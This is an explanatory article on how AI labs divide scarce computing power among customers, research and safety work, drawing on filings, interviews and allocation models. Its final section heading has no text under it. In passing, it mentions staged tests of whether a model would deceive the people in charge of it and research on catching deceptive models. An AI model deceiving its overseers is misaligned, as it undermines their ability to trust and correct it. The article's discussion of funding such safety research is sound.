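# How AI labs divide scarce computing power between customers, research and safety work

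## What an AI lab uses its chips for, and why they run short

AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, use largely the same chips to answer customers' requests, train new models and do research. In March 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released an image generator that drew a million new users in under an hour. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later told Bloomberg that the company had borrowed computing power from its research division and slowed the release of other features to keep the generator running, Okemwa reports in *OpenAI was forced to do a lot of unnatural things*.

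Teams inside an AI lab compete for chips all the time, not only during sudden surges in demand. In *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman said that computing power had been scarce at the company for many years. He said every team has people whose productivity depends directly on how much of it they get, and that the most intense internal conversations are about who gets what. Researchers who study whether the models are safe are among those competing for it.

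### What the chips do

*Compute* is the usual short word for computing power used for AI. It comes from *accelerators*, chips that do the huge number of multiplications in an AI model many at a time. The Nvidia GPUs (graphics processing units) that fill AI data centers are related to the smaller graphics cards in gaming PCs, while Google designs its own accelerator, the TPU. Different sources measure compute in chips, chip-hours (one chip running for one hour), arithmetic operations or money. These units are hard to convert into one another because an older chip does less work in an hour and rents for less.

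*Serving* means running a finished model to answer requests from users and paying customers. Someone who asks ChatGPT to shorten an email uses part of an accelerator for a few seconds. Engineers call this inference, though strictly that word covers running a finished model for any purpose, including *internal use*, where the lab's own staff and research agents make the requests. Brockman gave the example of a colleague in communications who had Codex, OpenAI's agent, organize a press event and ask the guests about their dietary restrictions.

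A *final training run* produces a model the lab releases. It can use many thousands of connected chips for weeks or months. Labs run *experiments* first. For example, a team might train two small models on different mixtures of text and keep the mixture that produces the better model. Many experiments don't lead to improvements, and nobody can tell beforehand which ones will. *Research compute* is the computing power used for experiments, training runs and other development work, whether or not the work leads to a product.

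*Safety compute* is the part of research compute that a lab uses to study or reduce risks from its models. A clear example is running a new model through thousands of staged situations to see whether it would deceive the people in charge of it. Many other cases are less clear. Teaching a model to refuse a request for a poison recipe reduces a risk, but it is also ordinary product work, since few businesses would buy a model that answered. A filter that scans customers' requests for misuse runs alongside serving, so a lab could count it as serving instead. Labs draw the boundary differently, and a lab could double its reported safety compute by reclassifying existing work. The boundary between internal use and research is also unclear. When an agent writes the code for an experiment, the chips it runs on could count as either.

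### Why supply lags behind demand

An accelerator needs memory chips, a server, a building, cooling and a large supply of electricity, and each of these has its own wait. For *What Nvidia's Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania*, Martin (2026) spoke to firms that install Nvidia systems for other businesses and found that waits sometimes stretched to a year. One firm had heard 12 to 16 weeks from Dell, while the server maker Supermicro could ship certain models in about two weeks because it had bought stock in advance at its own risk.

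Labs order on a much longer horizon than those businesses. In October 2026, Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published the prospectus for its stock market listing. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company has compute agreements that begin in 2026 and 2027 and run from one to 20 years, and that it has signed for further capacity beginning between 2028 and 2031. A November amendment to the prospectus put Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations at $900.9 billion, mostly for computing, with $70.7 billion due within twelve months of the end of September, according to *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026).

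Customers make no such commitment. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to how much they use, and that many contracts let them use less, or leave, with little or no notice. Demand can therefore fall as fast as it can rise, while the lab must keep paying for capacity. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said there is "no hedge on earth" against buying too much compute (Axios, *AI's compute wars*). Buying too little also causes problems. Anthropic's paying customers ran into usage limits and outages, and when the company capped use at peak hours, OpenAI announced that it would double its own limits.

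In any given week, a lab has a nearly fixed number of chips and has to ration them. It can impose *rate limits*, which cap how much a customer may use a model in a given period. OpenAI did this when Altman said its GPUs were "melting" (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman says ChatGPT's viral image-generation AI is 'melting' OpenAI's GPUs*). A lab can also hold back a feature, take chips from another use, or keep *headroom*, serving capacity reserved for peaks in demand. Headroom is wasteful if it stands empty, so a lab has reason to fill it with *preemptible jobs*, work that it can stop at short notice and resume later from a saved state. Anthropic schedules training around peak hours, a person familiar with the matter told Axios.

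The one quick way for a lab to get more computing power is to take over an existing data center. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which now includes his AI lab xAI, had trouble linking its Colossus 1 site to its other data centers and rented it to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, according to *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). Such a deal eases one lab's shortage but doesn't increase the world's supply of chips, and it depends on someone having a data center to spare.

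### Who rents and who owns

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute. Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. Google, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX have their own AI labs and own data centers on a very large scale. Google and Microsoft also sell computing power to outsiders through their cloud businesses, and SpaceX rents out whole clusters. Meta needs its chips for the feeds and advertising on Facebook and Instagram as well as for its AI research.

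Anthropic rents computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which compete with it in AI, and it has warned investors that they could put their own computing needs first. All three have also invested in Anthropic and buy its models, so it is hard to predict how any of them would act in a severe shortage. Anthropic has built software that spreads its work over several suppliers' chips, partly to depend less on any one supplier.

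A company that owns its chips avoids that problem, but it also has outside customers who want to use them. Google's researchers, for example, compete for accelerators with Google's own products and with its cloud customers, including Anthropic, a rival lab.

The distinction between renting and owning compute is also becoming less clear. Google pays SpaceX $920 million a month for compute under an agreement that lasts until June 2029, according to the Chinese news report 凤凰网's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* (2026). Anthropic has begun a program called Anthropic Direct, in which partners find the land and power and manage the data centers while Anthropic leases the compute inside. Anthropic is still renting, but from fewer competitors. Forlini puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five-year leases.

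### Opportunity cost, share and amount

Anthropic must pay much of what it has promised its suppliers even if its customers use little computing power. Once a lab has signed such a contract, it owes the rent whether or not it runs a particular experiment, so the rent is a poor measure of what the experiment costs. A better measure is *opportunity cost*, the value of the best other use the lab could have made of the same chips.

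Even Nvidia, which makes the chips, doesn't have enough for its own researchers. Bryan Catanzaro, who leads a research division there, told Goldman (2026), in *Even Nvidia's own research teams can't get enough GPUs*, that his teams' main complaint is that they want more GPUs, and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, will answer that "those are sold." When Nvidia gives a GPU to Catanzaro's lab, it gives up what a customer would have paid for it, which is over $30,000.

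The opportunity cost of using a chip changes by the hour. An experiment run at three in the morning, when traffic is low, may displace almost nothing, while the same experiment on the afternoon of a popular launch displaces paying customers. Serving customers has an opportunity cost too, since the same chip could have been running an experiment. A lab can look up the revenue from serving customers in its accounts, but it can only guess at what the experiment would have found. That difference probably matters a good deal when a manager chooses between them.

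A lab's compute has grown so fast that a use's share of the total can fall while the amount it receives rises, and the two are easy to confuse. Suppose a lab has 100,000 identical chips and gives 60,000 to research, including 3,000 for safety work. A year later it has 300,000 chips and gives 120,000 to research, including 4,500 for safety. Research has twice as many chips, but its share has dropped from 60% to 40%. Safety work has 50% more chips, but its share has halved from 3% to 1.5%, so an admirer and a critic of the lab could each cite a correct figure.

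Whether the number of chips or the share matters depends on the question. A team whose experiment needs 4,000 chips only needs to know the number, which was too low in the first year but is high enough in the second. The share matters for judging whether safety research keeps pace with the models it is supposed to examine. Percentages also need a denominator. The 3,000 safety chips in the first year were 3% of the lab's compute but 5% of its research compute. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that less than a third of Anthropic's compute bill in the first half of 2026 went on serving customers, and most of the rest on research and development. These shares alone don't show whether researchers had more chips than a year earlier.

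### The shortage in late 2026

In late August 2026 Nvidia told investors that its customers' forecasts implied that its revenue would double the following year. It expected growth of only about 70%, because its suppliers could not produce enough. Martin calculates that customers will go without more than $100 billion of equipment they want. Memory chips were the tightest constraint, and Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, acknowledged that building AI data centers was a large part of the reason.

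By November there were signs of slack. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a "sudden overhang of supply" in recent weeks. Ornn, a firm that tracks the rents people actually pay for GPUs, recorded falls for three Nvidia models, which the account SpaceX资讯 (2026), in *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*, relayed from a Chinese financial news service:

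| Nvidia chip | Rent per chip-hour, late November 2026 | Fall from recent peak |
|---|---|---|
| H200 (the oldest of the three) | $6.53 | 16% since November 11 |
| B200 | $9.07 | 8.8% since November 8 |
| B300 (the newest) | $10.87 | 24% since mid-October |

SpaceX cut its price for small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips (the family that includes the B200 and B300) from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. That is roughly what its largest tenants pay, so small customers no longer pay extra to get chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis also told its clients that Anthropic would not renew its lease on a SpaceX cluster of about 50,000 H200s, and that SpaceX was already offering those chips to others for early 2027 at about $5 an hour.

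Musk disputes the more pessimistic interpretation. According to 凤凰网, he said Anthropic had told him it would very probably keep renting and wanted much more, and that Google wanted more too. He also said prices were falling for deployments of roughly 5,000 GPUs or fewer, while some tightly connected clusters were becoming more expensive, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026). His claims are less reliable because he is the seller.

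Rents fell furthest for the B300, so the slack is not confined to aging chips. A division by size fits the facts better. Small lots have become easier to find, while the tens of thousands of closely connected chips that a final training run needs may be as scarce as ever. The evidence that these large clusters are still scarce comes mostly from Musk. Rents were still rising a few weeks before they fell, so the drop is too recent to show that the shortage has ended. If the division by size holds, it will help researchers with modest experiments sooner than teams planning the next big model.

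### The two disputes

Because chips are scarce, people disagree about whether serving customers leaves less computing power for research. A chip serving customers can't run experiments at the same time, but revenue from those customers lets the lab rent more chips. Which effect is larger may vary between labs and from year to year.

People also disagree about whether safety research needs a *reserved share* of compute, which other teams cannot claim however urgent their need, or whether a lab's leaders should weigh each request as it comes. OpenAI promised something like a reserved share in 2023, when it pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then to the safety of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The two disputes are separate, because someone can believe that customers pay for research many times over and still doubt that much of the extra compute will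 reach safety researchers.

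## Two views: serving customers takes compute from research, or pays for it

### The squeeze

Some people think customers crowd out research because a lab has a fixed number of chips on any given day. Customers sign contracts at a known price, so a manager who gives chips to an experiment instead gives up known revenue for an uncertain result. That choice is harder to defend the further the idea is from any product.

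Bloomberg reported in May 2026 that some of Google's researchers feel they lose chips to customers. The Star also ran the article, under the title *Google’s own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing*. Oren Etzioni, a veteran AI researcher at the University of Washington, said that "every TPU has three suitors" at Google, because the AI lab, the search business and the cloud business all want the same chips. He thought a "pie-in-the-sky project" was in a tough position when competing with a customer who brings in revenue.

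In the summer of 2025, Andrew Dai, a researcher in Google's AI lab, photographed a board game and asked Gemini, the company's main model, who was winning. Neither Gemini nor its rivals could identify the leading player. Dai wanted to build a model that understood images better, but concluded that he would never get enough compute for it at Google and left to found a startup, Elorian. He said researchers who want compute now tend to choose short-term questions whose answers might be used in the next Gemini. If he is right, the shortage of compute affects the kind of research people do as well as the amount.

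Much of this testimony describes research competing for compute with other research rather than with customers. Dai said the pool for individual researchers shrinks when Google trains a large model. Tom McGrath, who left in 2023, described compute as a reward for joining the big training run and said that those who stay out "won't have any accelerators." Even if Google turned away every cloud customer, Dai's board game might still wait behind Gemini. Commercial pressure is part of the reason Gemini comes first, but it affects researchers less directly than if customers took their chips.

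Several of these sources now run startups, which gives them some reason to describe Google as a hard place for bold ideas. Anna Goldie, who left Google's AI lab, DeepMind, to co-found Ricursive Intelligence, said Google had offered her more compute to stay, so it did have compute for someone it badly wanted to keep. After raising $335 million, she got about as much compute outside Google.

Google replied that it has a rigorous process for balancing today's customers against long-term research. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has said that leaders make sure DeepMind has what it needs to build cutting-edge models. His assurance addresses the fear that serving customers will leave Gemini short of compute, but not Dai's complaint. Google Cloud's backlog, which is contracted work not yet booked as revenue, had nearly doubled in a quarter to more than $460 billion. Part of that backlog presumably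 depends on chips Google hasn't installed yet, so customers may be ahead of researchers for future capacity too.

Greg Brockman of OpenAI said in a company video that moving compute from research to the image generator in March 2025 "was really sacrificing the future for the present," according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy*. In 2026 he told a conference that the world would not have enough compute to satisfy all the demand, Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI's Plan To Win* reports. If he is right, labs will have paying customers for any chips they add, and the pressure on research will continue.

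### The flywheel

Brockman nevertheless wants more customers. OpenAI followed his video with a graphic titled "OpenAI's Compute Flywheel," in which more compute leads to better products, which lead to more revenue. In business, a flywheel is a cycle that feeds itself, named after a heavy wheel that is hard to start but then keeps turning.

OpenAI's finance chief gave a fuller version in January 2026. Friar (2026), in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, wrote that compute powers research, research produces stronger models, stronger models make better products, and "revenue funds the next wave of compute and innovation." On this account a researcher who resents the customers is resenting the people who will pay for next year's chips. She published three years of figures, with compute in gigawatts, a measure of the electrical power that data centers draw:

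| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's compute (gigawatts) | 0.2 | 0.6 | about 1.9 |
| Annualized revenue | $2 billion | $6 billion | over $20 billion |
| Revenue per gigawatt | $10 billion | $10 billion | about $10.5 billion |

The ratio in the last row is remarkably steady. Friar takes the match between compute and revenue as a sign that OpenAI would have grown faster with more chips. That may well be true, but it would only mean that compute produces revenue, and the flywheel also requires revenue to pay for compute. Dario Amodei of Anthropic estimates that a gigawatt costs very roughly $10 to $15 billion a year. On that estimate, OpenAI's 2025 revenue at best covered the rent on the compute it already had, and could not have paid to triple it. The figures also cover all of OpenAI's compute, so they don't show whether researchers got any of the increase.

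Investors made up the difference. OpenAI raised $122 billion in 2026, Big Technology reports, and much of it will go toward data centers. Customers still matter because investors look at how many a company has before committing money. Friar writes that OpenAI commits capital in stages as demand appears. Gizmodo sees a company that passes money around a handful of partners without much to show for it.

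Anthropic comes closer to funding itself from customer revenue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus as showing that it has raised $141 billion, still has $131 billion on hand, and took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026. By that reckoning, it has used only about $10 billion of investors' money, and customers have covered the rest of its bills.

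The same cash also helps the other side of the argument. A company with $131 billion in the bank can afford to rent more chips this month if any are available, so one more customer brings in money it can't immediately use and takes up chips it can't immediately replace. Money matters more over a longer period. Mowshowitz, using the October prospectus, puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. The $131 billion is about a sixth of that, and customers or new investors will have to provide the rest. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offered about 801 million new shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, or $56 to $63 billion before fees, to investors who would be buying a claim on revenue from customers.

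A lab that halves the chips it needs per answer could give the other half to research or use them to answer more requests. OpenAI has designed its own serving chip, Jalapeño, and Friar (2026) predicts in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* that cheaper answers will lead customers to ask for many more of them. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after the Victorian who noticed that more efficient steam engines raised Britain's use of coal. Friar adds that growth pays for research, infrastructure and safety. But if she is right about demand, researchers will get the chips saved by efficiency only if someone decides they should.

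### Amodei's account of the split

In February 2026 Amodei used a toy model of the industry, which he said did not describe Anthropic, to explain to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel how a lab ends up dividing its compute. In the model, a lab pays $100 billion a year for compute and expects to use half for serving customers and half for training. The serving half supports $150 billion of revenue, so the lab makes a $50 billion profit.

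The lab has to order its data centers a year or two ahead, however, and demand may turn out differently. The middle row below is Amodei's example, and the other two apply his ratio of $3 of revenue to each $1 of serving compute:

| Compute that customers use | Compute left for research | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | $70 billion | $90 billion | a loss of $10 billion |
| $50 billion, as forecast | $50 billion | $150 billion | $50 billion |
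| $70 billion | $30 billion | $210 billion | $110 billion |

Amodei said a lab chooses its total compute and has a target for how to split it between customers and research, but the actual split "gets determined by demand. It doesn't get determined by you." When demand exceeds the forecast, he said, "research gets squeezed" and the lab becomes more profitable. When demand falls short of the forecast, the lab loses money but trains stronger models.

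A lab has more control than that, since it can cap usage or raise prices. Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, described a firmer policy three months later, in an interview published as Invest Like the Best's *Krishna Rao* (2026). According to a machine-made transcript, Sozai's *Inside Anthropic’s $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, he said there is a level of compute for model development "that we will not go below," even if that makes customers harder to serve. This doesn't strictly contradict Amodei, who was describing a simplified industry rather than Anthropic itself. Rao didn't say how high the minimum is, and outsiders can't tell how often it has changed the way Anthropic divides its compute. The minimum also applies to "model development," which certainly includes the next Claude but doesn't necessarily include more speculative research.

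Amodei accepts that within a single year, serving customers takes compute from research, but he thinks it funds research over several years. A lab that used all its compute for training would have no revenue, so "they couldn't raise money, they couldn't do compute deals." If it only served its current model, it would soon fall behind and lose its customers. Every lab therefore divides its compute between training and serving customers.

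Amodei argued that the share should be near the middle because returns to research are logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of research compute produces roughly the same gain. Raising research from 5% of the budget to 25% multiplies it by five. Raising it from 50% to 70% adds the same number of chips but multiplies research compute by only 1.4, which yields about a fifth as much gain. He thought the money would be better spent on serving customers or hiring engineers.

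Patel was not convinced. He argued that if AI is about to become as valuable as Amodei predicts, a lab should put well over half its compute into research and accept the losses, since even a diminished return on a "genius" could be large. Amodei answered that the diminishing returns he meant begin only after a lab is already spending $50 billion a year. They disagreed about how quickly returns to research compute diminish, and neither offered a measurement.

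Another of Amodei's examples counts against the simplest form of the funding view. A model costs $1 billion to train, then earns $4 billion and costs $1 billion to serve, while the lab spends $10 billion training its successor. The old model earns back its costs but contributes only $3 billion toward the new one, so investors have to provide the other $7 billion. Customers pay for the next model in full only once training costs grow more slowly.

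Buying enough chips for everyone could bankrupt a lab, according to Amodei. It might order $1 trillion a year of compute for 2027 because it expects revenue to keep growing tenfold, then be unable to pay if revenue came to $800 billion. Fortune (2026) contrasts his caution with the hundreds of billions a year that the largest cloud companies are committing, and Axios reports that he would rather lose customers temporarily than buy too much. Patel suggested that this caution means systematically underinvesting in compute. Amodei denied it and said that demand is hard to predict. Still, a lab that fears bankruptcy more than shortage will order on the low side, so it will have too few chips more often than too many. If customers come first in those shortages, cautious buying is one reason research has less compute.

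### An invented lab

Both views can be right at different times, and a simple example shows when. A hypothetical lab rents 100 units of compute for 1 a year each, and each unit that serves customers earns 2 a year. Research uses 60 units and customers use 40, so the lab earns 80 a year and investors cover the other 20 it needs to keep all 100 units.

Now the lab moves 20 units from research to serving, which leaves 40 for research. The 60 serving units earn enough to rent 120 units the following year. If the lab keeps giving customers 60% and research 40%, its compute grows by 20% every year without help from investors.

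| Year | Total compute after the move | Research that year | Research to date | Research to date without the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| 2 | 120 | 48 | 88 | 120 |
| 3 | 144 | 57.6 | 145.6 | 180 |
| 4 | 172.8 | 69.1 | 214.7 | 240 |
| 5 | 207.4 | 82.9 | 297.7 | 300 |
| 6 | 248.8 | 99.5 | 397.2 | 360 |

Research passes its old level of 60 in the fourth year, but the lab's total research doesn't overtake what it would have done without the move until the sixth. A researcher who loses a project in the first year has good reason to complain, and may well have left by the fourth. The lab's finance chief can also make a good case for the move, if several conditions hold.

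*This assumes the lab can get more chips.* If no one will rent it more computing power, research stays at 40 permanently and the surplus goes unspent. If supply is instead frozen for two years and growth then begins as before, research passes 60 in the sixth year and the running total catches up only in the ninth, ignoring the lab's savings.

*Customers keep paying enough.* The lab needs to earn 1.67 on each serving unit to stay the same size. If competition lowers earnings per unit from 2 to 1.5, the 60 serving units earn 90, and the lab shrinks by a tenth a year. Research then falls from 40 to 36 and then to 32.4, so researchers lose compute first to the move and again as the lab shrinks. Users who pay nothing also lower average earnings per unit. Falling rents would offset falling prices, but not for a lab that has signed long leases at the old rent, which is the danger Kahn sees in Anthropic's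 commitments.

*Investors would not have paid anyway.* If they had been willing to finance growth of 20% a year at the original split, research would have gone from 60 to 72 to 86.4, and reached 149 in the sixth year. The lab that turned to its customers reaches only 99.5 by then and never catches up. But investors would have had to put in 40 for the second year and more each year after that, about 298 in all by the sixth year, for a lab that was holding back from its customers. Goldie's $335 million shows that investors do sometimes pay for research compute in a young company. They are probably less likely to put in tens of billions if the company has no fast-growing business.

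The arithmetic assumes that research keeps its 40% share, but doesn't guarantee it. If the lab gives every new unit of compute to waiting customers, it grows even faster, but research stays at 40 units. The funding view therefore requires both growth and a decision to share it, and the flywheel graphic doesn't show who makes that decision.

### The best split in theory

If demand doesn't set the split, a lab needs another way to choose it. The research group Epoch AI bases a rule on the fact that a lab can often get equally good answers in two ways. The lab can use more compute for training, for example by training a small model for longer, so that each answer takes less compute. Epoch AI also lists distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger model's outputs, as a way to do this. Alternatively, the lab can use less compute for training and more for inference, for example by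 having the model make several attempts and keeping the best.

Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* gives a rule of thumb that using ten times as much compute for training cuts the compute needed for inference by about nine-tenths. A lab that uses 1 unit for training and 100 for inference can therefore switch to 10 units for each, give its users the same answers, and cut its total from 101 units to 20. When a tenfold increase in one allows a tenfold cut in the other, an equal split always uses the least compute in total.

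For an uneven trade, suppose that multiplying training by 10<sup>β</sup> lets the lab divide inference by 10<sup>α</sup>. Write *T* for training compute and *I* for inference compute. At the cheapest point a tiny shift in either direction must leave the total unchanged, which gives α*I* = β*T*. Training's share of the total is then

*T* / (*T* + *I*) = α / (α + β).

If ten times more training saves 99% of the inference, then β is 1 and α is 2, and training should get two-thirds of the compute. With 300 units, that means 200 for training and 100 for inference. A lab that had split them 150 and 150 could get the same performance with about 283 units by shifting some compute from inference to training. The best split isn't very sensitive to α. With β at 1, one use should get more than ten times as much compute as the other only if α is above 10 or below 0.1, and Epoch AI finds no evidence for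 tradeoffs that lopsided. It warns that the known techniques for trading training against inference could reach their limits, after which a lab with enough users would spend most of its compute on inference regardless of its preference.

This gives some support to the view that serving customers pays for research. The best split of compute between training and inference doesn't depend on how many customers there are. If doubling training compute halves the inference compute each query needs, then when demand doubles, the way to serve everyone equally well with the least compute is to raise both training and total inference by about 1.4 times. More customers make a well-trained model more worthwhile, so a lab that takes chips from training to meet lasting growth in demand wastes money.

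This calculation offers little to researchers like Dai, however. It counts "training" as making the model that customers use and leaves out experiments that lead nowhere. A lab could therefore follow the rule exactly and still refuse every experiment that seemed unlikely to succeed. Epoch AI also assumes that the lab knows its future demand, but it doesn't, and Amodei's whole account depends on that uncertainty.

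Later models add detail but don't settle how compute should be split. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) solves a simplified case in which a fixed budget is divided between training samples and repeated attempts at a question. More training makes each further attempt more useful, up to a point. Until then, the best split gives more to training than a simple calculation would suggest. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automates the economy, treats training mainly as a way to widen the range of tasks AI can do, and inference mainly as a way to put more AI systems to work on them.

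Forecasts of the split differ widely. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) notes that GATE puts training at 90% of compute in 2024 and 70% in 2028, while the paper's own baseline puts it at 30% by the end of 2027. Part of the gap comes from definitions, since the other 70% in that baseline includes experiments and internal use as well as customers. Theory can rule out 5% and 95%, much as Amodei did, but it can't establish whether a lab that has gone from 60% to 40% has made a mistake.

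### Keeping the strongest models inside

Both views assume that a lab will sell its best model, an assumption that came into doubt in November 2026. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources who described a debate at the two companies over whether to stop releasing their strongest models and keep them for internal use. Many employees no longer believe that anyone can release these models safely, and some insiders want to stop training new ones.

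The companies have not adopted the idea. OpenAI said it has new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and that the company may slow down or hold back even when that is costly. Mills also describes a compromise in which a lab keeps the model to itself but sells products built on it for business, science and mathematics.

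If a lab kept its best model internal, its researchers would no longer compete with outside customers for the chips to run that model, but they would face more competition from the lab's other staff and its agents. Internal use is already large. Rao said that Anthropic could serve billions of dollars of revenue with the compute its employees use. Some of that internal use is itself research. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) distinguishes inference that improves a model's answers for outside users from inference that forms part of a more complex training program inside the lab. A lab that held back its best model would shift its inference toward the second kind. A human researcher with an unfashionable experiment could still lose out on chips to the many agents working on the next model.

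Holding back new models would remove the flywheel's step from stronger models to better products. Older models could keep earning money for a time, but Amodei's warning about falling behind applies to a lab that holds back while its rivals release. In the invented example, a drop in earnings from 2 to 1.5 per serving unit turns growth into decline. If every leading lab held back together, none would lose customers to the others, and prices might hold up better. Investors might also fund progress they could not buy as a product, although they would have to trust the lab's account of it. The middle course would keep more of the revenue and also more of the competition for chips.

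### Where the two views part

The two sides disagree about facts that can be at least partly checked. One is how long a lab waits for chips once it has the money, because the shortage lasts at least that long. Another is how much a lab earns from serving customers after paying for the compute, including what free users consume. It also matters whether the chips that serve customers could run the experiments researchers want, since using a chip for customers takes nothing from research if researchers couldn't use it.

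The share of new capacity that reaches researchers is the most informative of these facts, because a lab can grow for years without giving them any. It is harder to establish whether investors would have paid for that growth without the customers, since no leading lab has tried to grow that way at today's scale. The two views also disagree about what a lab loses when an experiment is delayed. The view that customers pay for research looks strong if the same team can run the experiment two years later with twice the chips, but later compute doesn't make up for the loss if the team leaves or a rival gets the result first.

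## Two views: safety research needs a guaranteed share, or leaders should judge case by case

A lab can double its research compute and give none of the increase to safety research. A guaranteed share could prevent that, but it would also restrict leaders who know what the projects need and how else the chips could be used.

### Why safety research might need a reserved share

If a lab finds a reliable way to catch a model that deceives its makers, everyone whom such a model might have harmed benefits, as do rival labs that copy the method, but only the lab that found it pays for the chips. Economists call a benefit to outsiders an externality, and companies tend to spend too little on anything that has one. This is true even if a lab's leaders consider every request carefully, because they weigh the lab's interests, not everyone's. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), in *Managing extreme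 AI risks amid rapid progress*, warned that companies might cut corners on safety while "leaving society to deal with the consequences."

Safety work can help labs recruit. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that when recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become much more interested in the practice. But a reputation for safety can outlast the work behind it. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) compares what three labs publish and attributes Anthropic's standing as the safety company mostly to its work from 2023. The comparison is only a rough guide because it gives every publication the same weight, but if it is right, recruits are partly rewarding Anthropic for work that is three years old.

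Safety research can also take a long time to produce results. Suppose a team needs a block of chips for six months and has to ask for it again every month. Even if leaders approve four requests out of five, the team has only a 26% chance of getting six approvals in a row. If it can save its work and resume after a refusal, the project takes seven and a half months on average, which is a tolerable delay. A reserved share therefore matters most for work that can't stop and restart. Refusals would probably also cluster around launches, when there is a new model to examine.

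The economist Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, gives another reason not to wait. Gan models a lab during the 18 months in which AI goes from automating programming to outperforming top experts at everything. In the model, the risk of catastrophe each month is the underlying danger multiplied by *e*<sup>−*S*</sup>, where *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding about 0.69 to *S* halves the risk in every later month, so knowledge gained earlier reduces total risk more.

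Gan considers a lab that gives 5% of its compute to safety and faces a 75% chance of catastrophe, then shifts compute from customers to safety until customers have lost about two months' worth of service. A constant safety share of 14.8% lowers the chance of catastrophe to 58%. If the lab instead gives safety 26% early on and then returns to 5%, the chance falls to 52% for the same loss of service. Gan took the 75% from a worked example by forecasters and assumed many of the other inputs, so the comparison is more informative than the percentages themselves. It supports giving safety researchers compute before the danger is obvious, when a manager judging case by case has the least reason to do so, but it also counts against a share that never changes.

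### What outsiders have proposed

Bengio and colleagues made the best-known proposal in a paper whose final version appeared in *Science* in May 2024. They asked large technology companies and public funding bodies to spend "at least one-third of their AI R&D budget" on a list of research problems and on "ensuring AI safety and ethical use." They described this as comparable to spending on AI capabilities, but a company that spent a third on safety and the rest on capabilities would be spending twice as much on capabilities.

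Their third is a share of the budget, including salaries, and doesn't specify how much computing power safety work should get. The list also covers a broad range of work, from tests for dangerous abilities and methods for seeing inside a model to efforts to reduce bias and defend society against AI-enabled threats. A lab could spend a third of its budget this way without giving much computing power to the people who study deceptive models.

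In *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), the forecasting group AI Futures Project suggests that the US government require AI companies to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research. That would leave at most 5% for making models more capable, so the main effect would be to slow AI development. The group would start with a safety minimum of about 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies misused all of it, and raise it once the rules seemed to work. It is confident that strict limits make sense by the time AI can fully automate programming, but recommends trying a safety minimum of 5% to 20% now.

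The only lab figure to compare with these proposals comes from Anthropic. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimates how the company divides its compute. Safety work took about 6% of research compute from July 13 to 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

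| | Share for safety | Share of what | What counts as safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | at least a third | AI research budget | safety and ethical use |
| AI Futures Project, to start | about 5% | all compute | published safety research, or compute donated to safety nonprofits |
| AI Futures Project, later | 25% | all compute | the same |
| Anthropic's estimate for one week | about 6% | research compute | what the company labels as safety |

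If research takes around 70% of Anthropic's compute, then 6% of research compute is about 4% of the total. The 25% minimum would be roughly six times that share.

A lab that reserves a share of compute for safety must still decide whether to take the chips from research or from customers. Gan finds that the better choice depends partly on how much compute research already uses. Slowing research delays better models for customers, but cutting a large research program by a few percent causes little delay. In his model, the lab loses less by taking chips from research once research uses more than about 64% of compute. At least 73% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers, so Gan concludes that the chips should come from research. But that 73% includes compute for free users, so research's true share could be below 64%.

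The labs' own policy proposals focus on measures other than a guaranteed share of compute. Amodei's November essay sets out five principles for a law, none of which is a share of compute: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside labs, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law begins its list of minimum requirements with evaluations for severe risks. Six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord in September 2026 that commits them to monitor their models, but Gan notes that it doesn't reserve any compute for safety research.

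### The case for judgment

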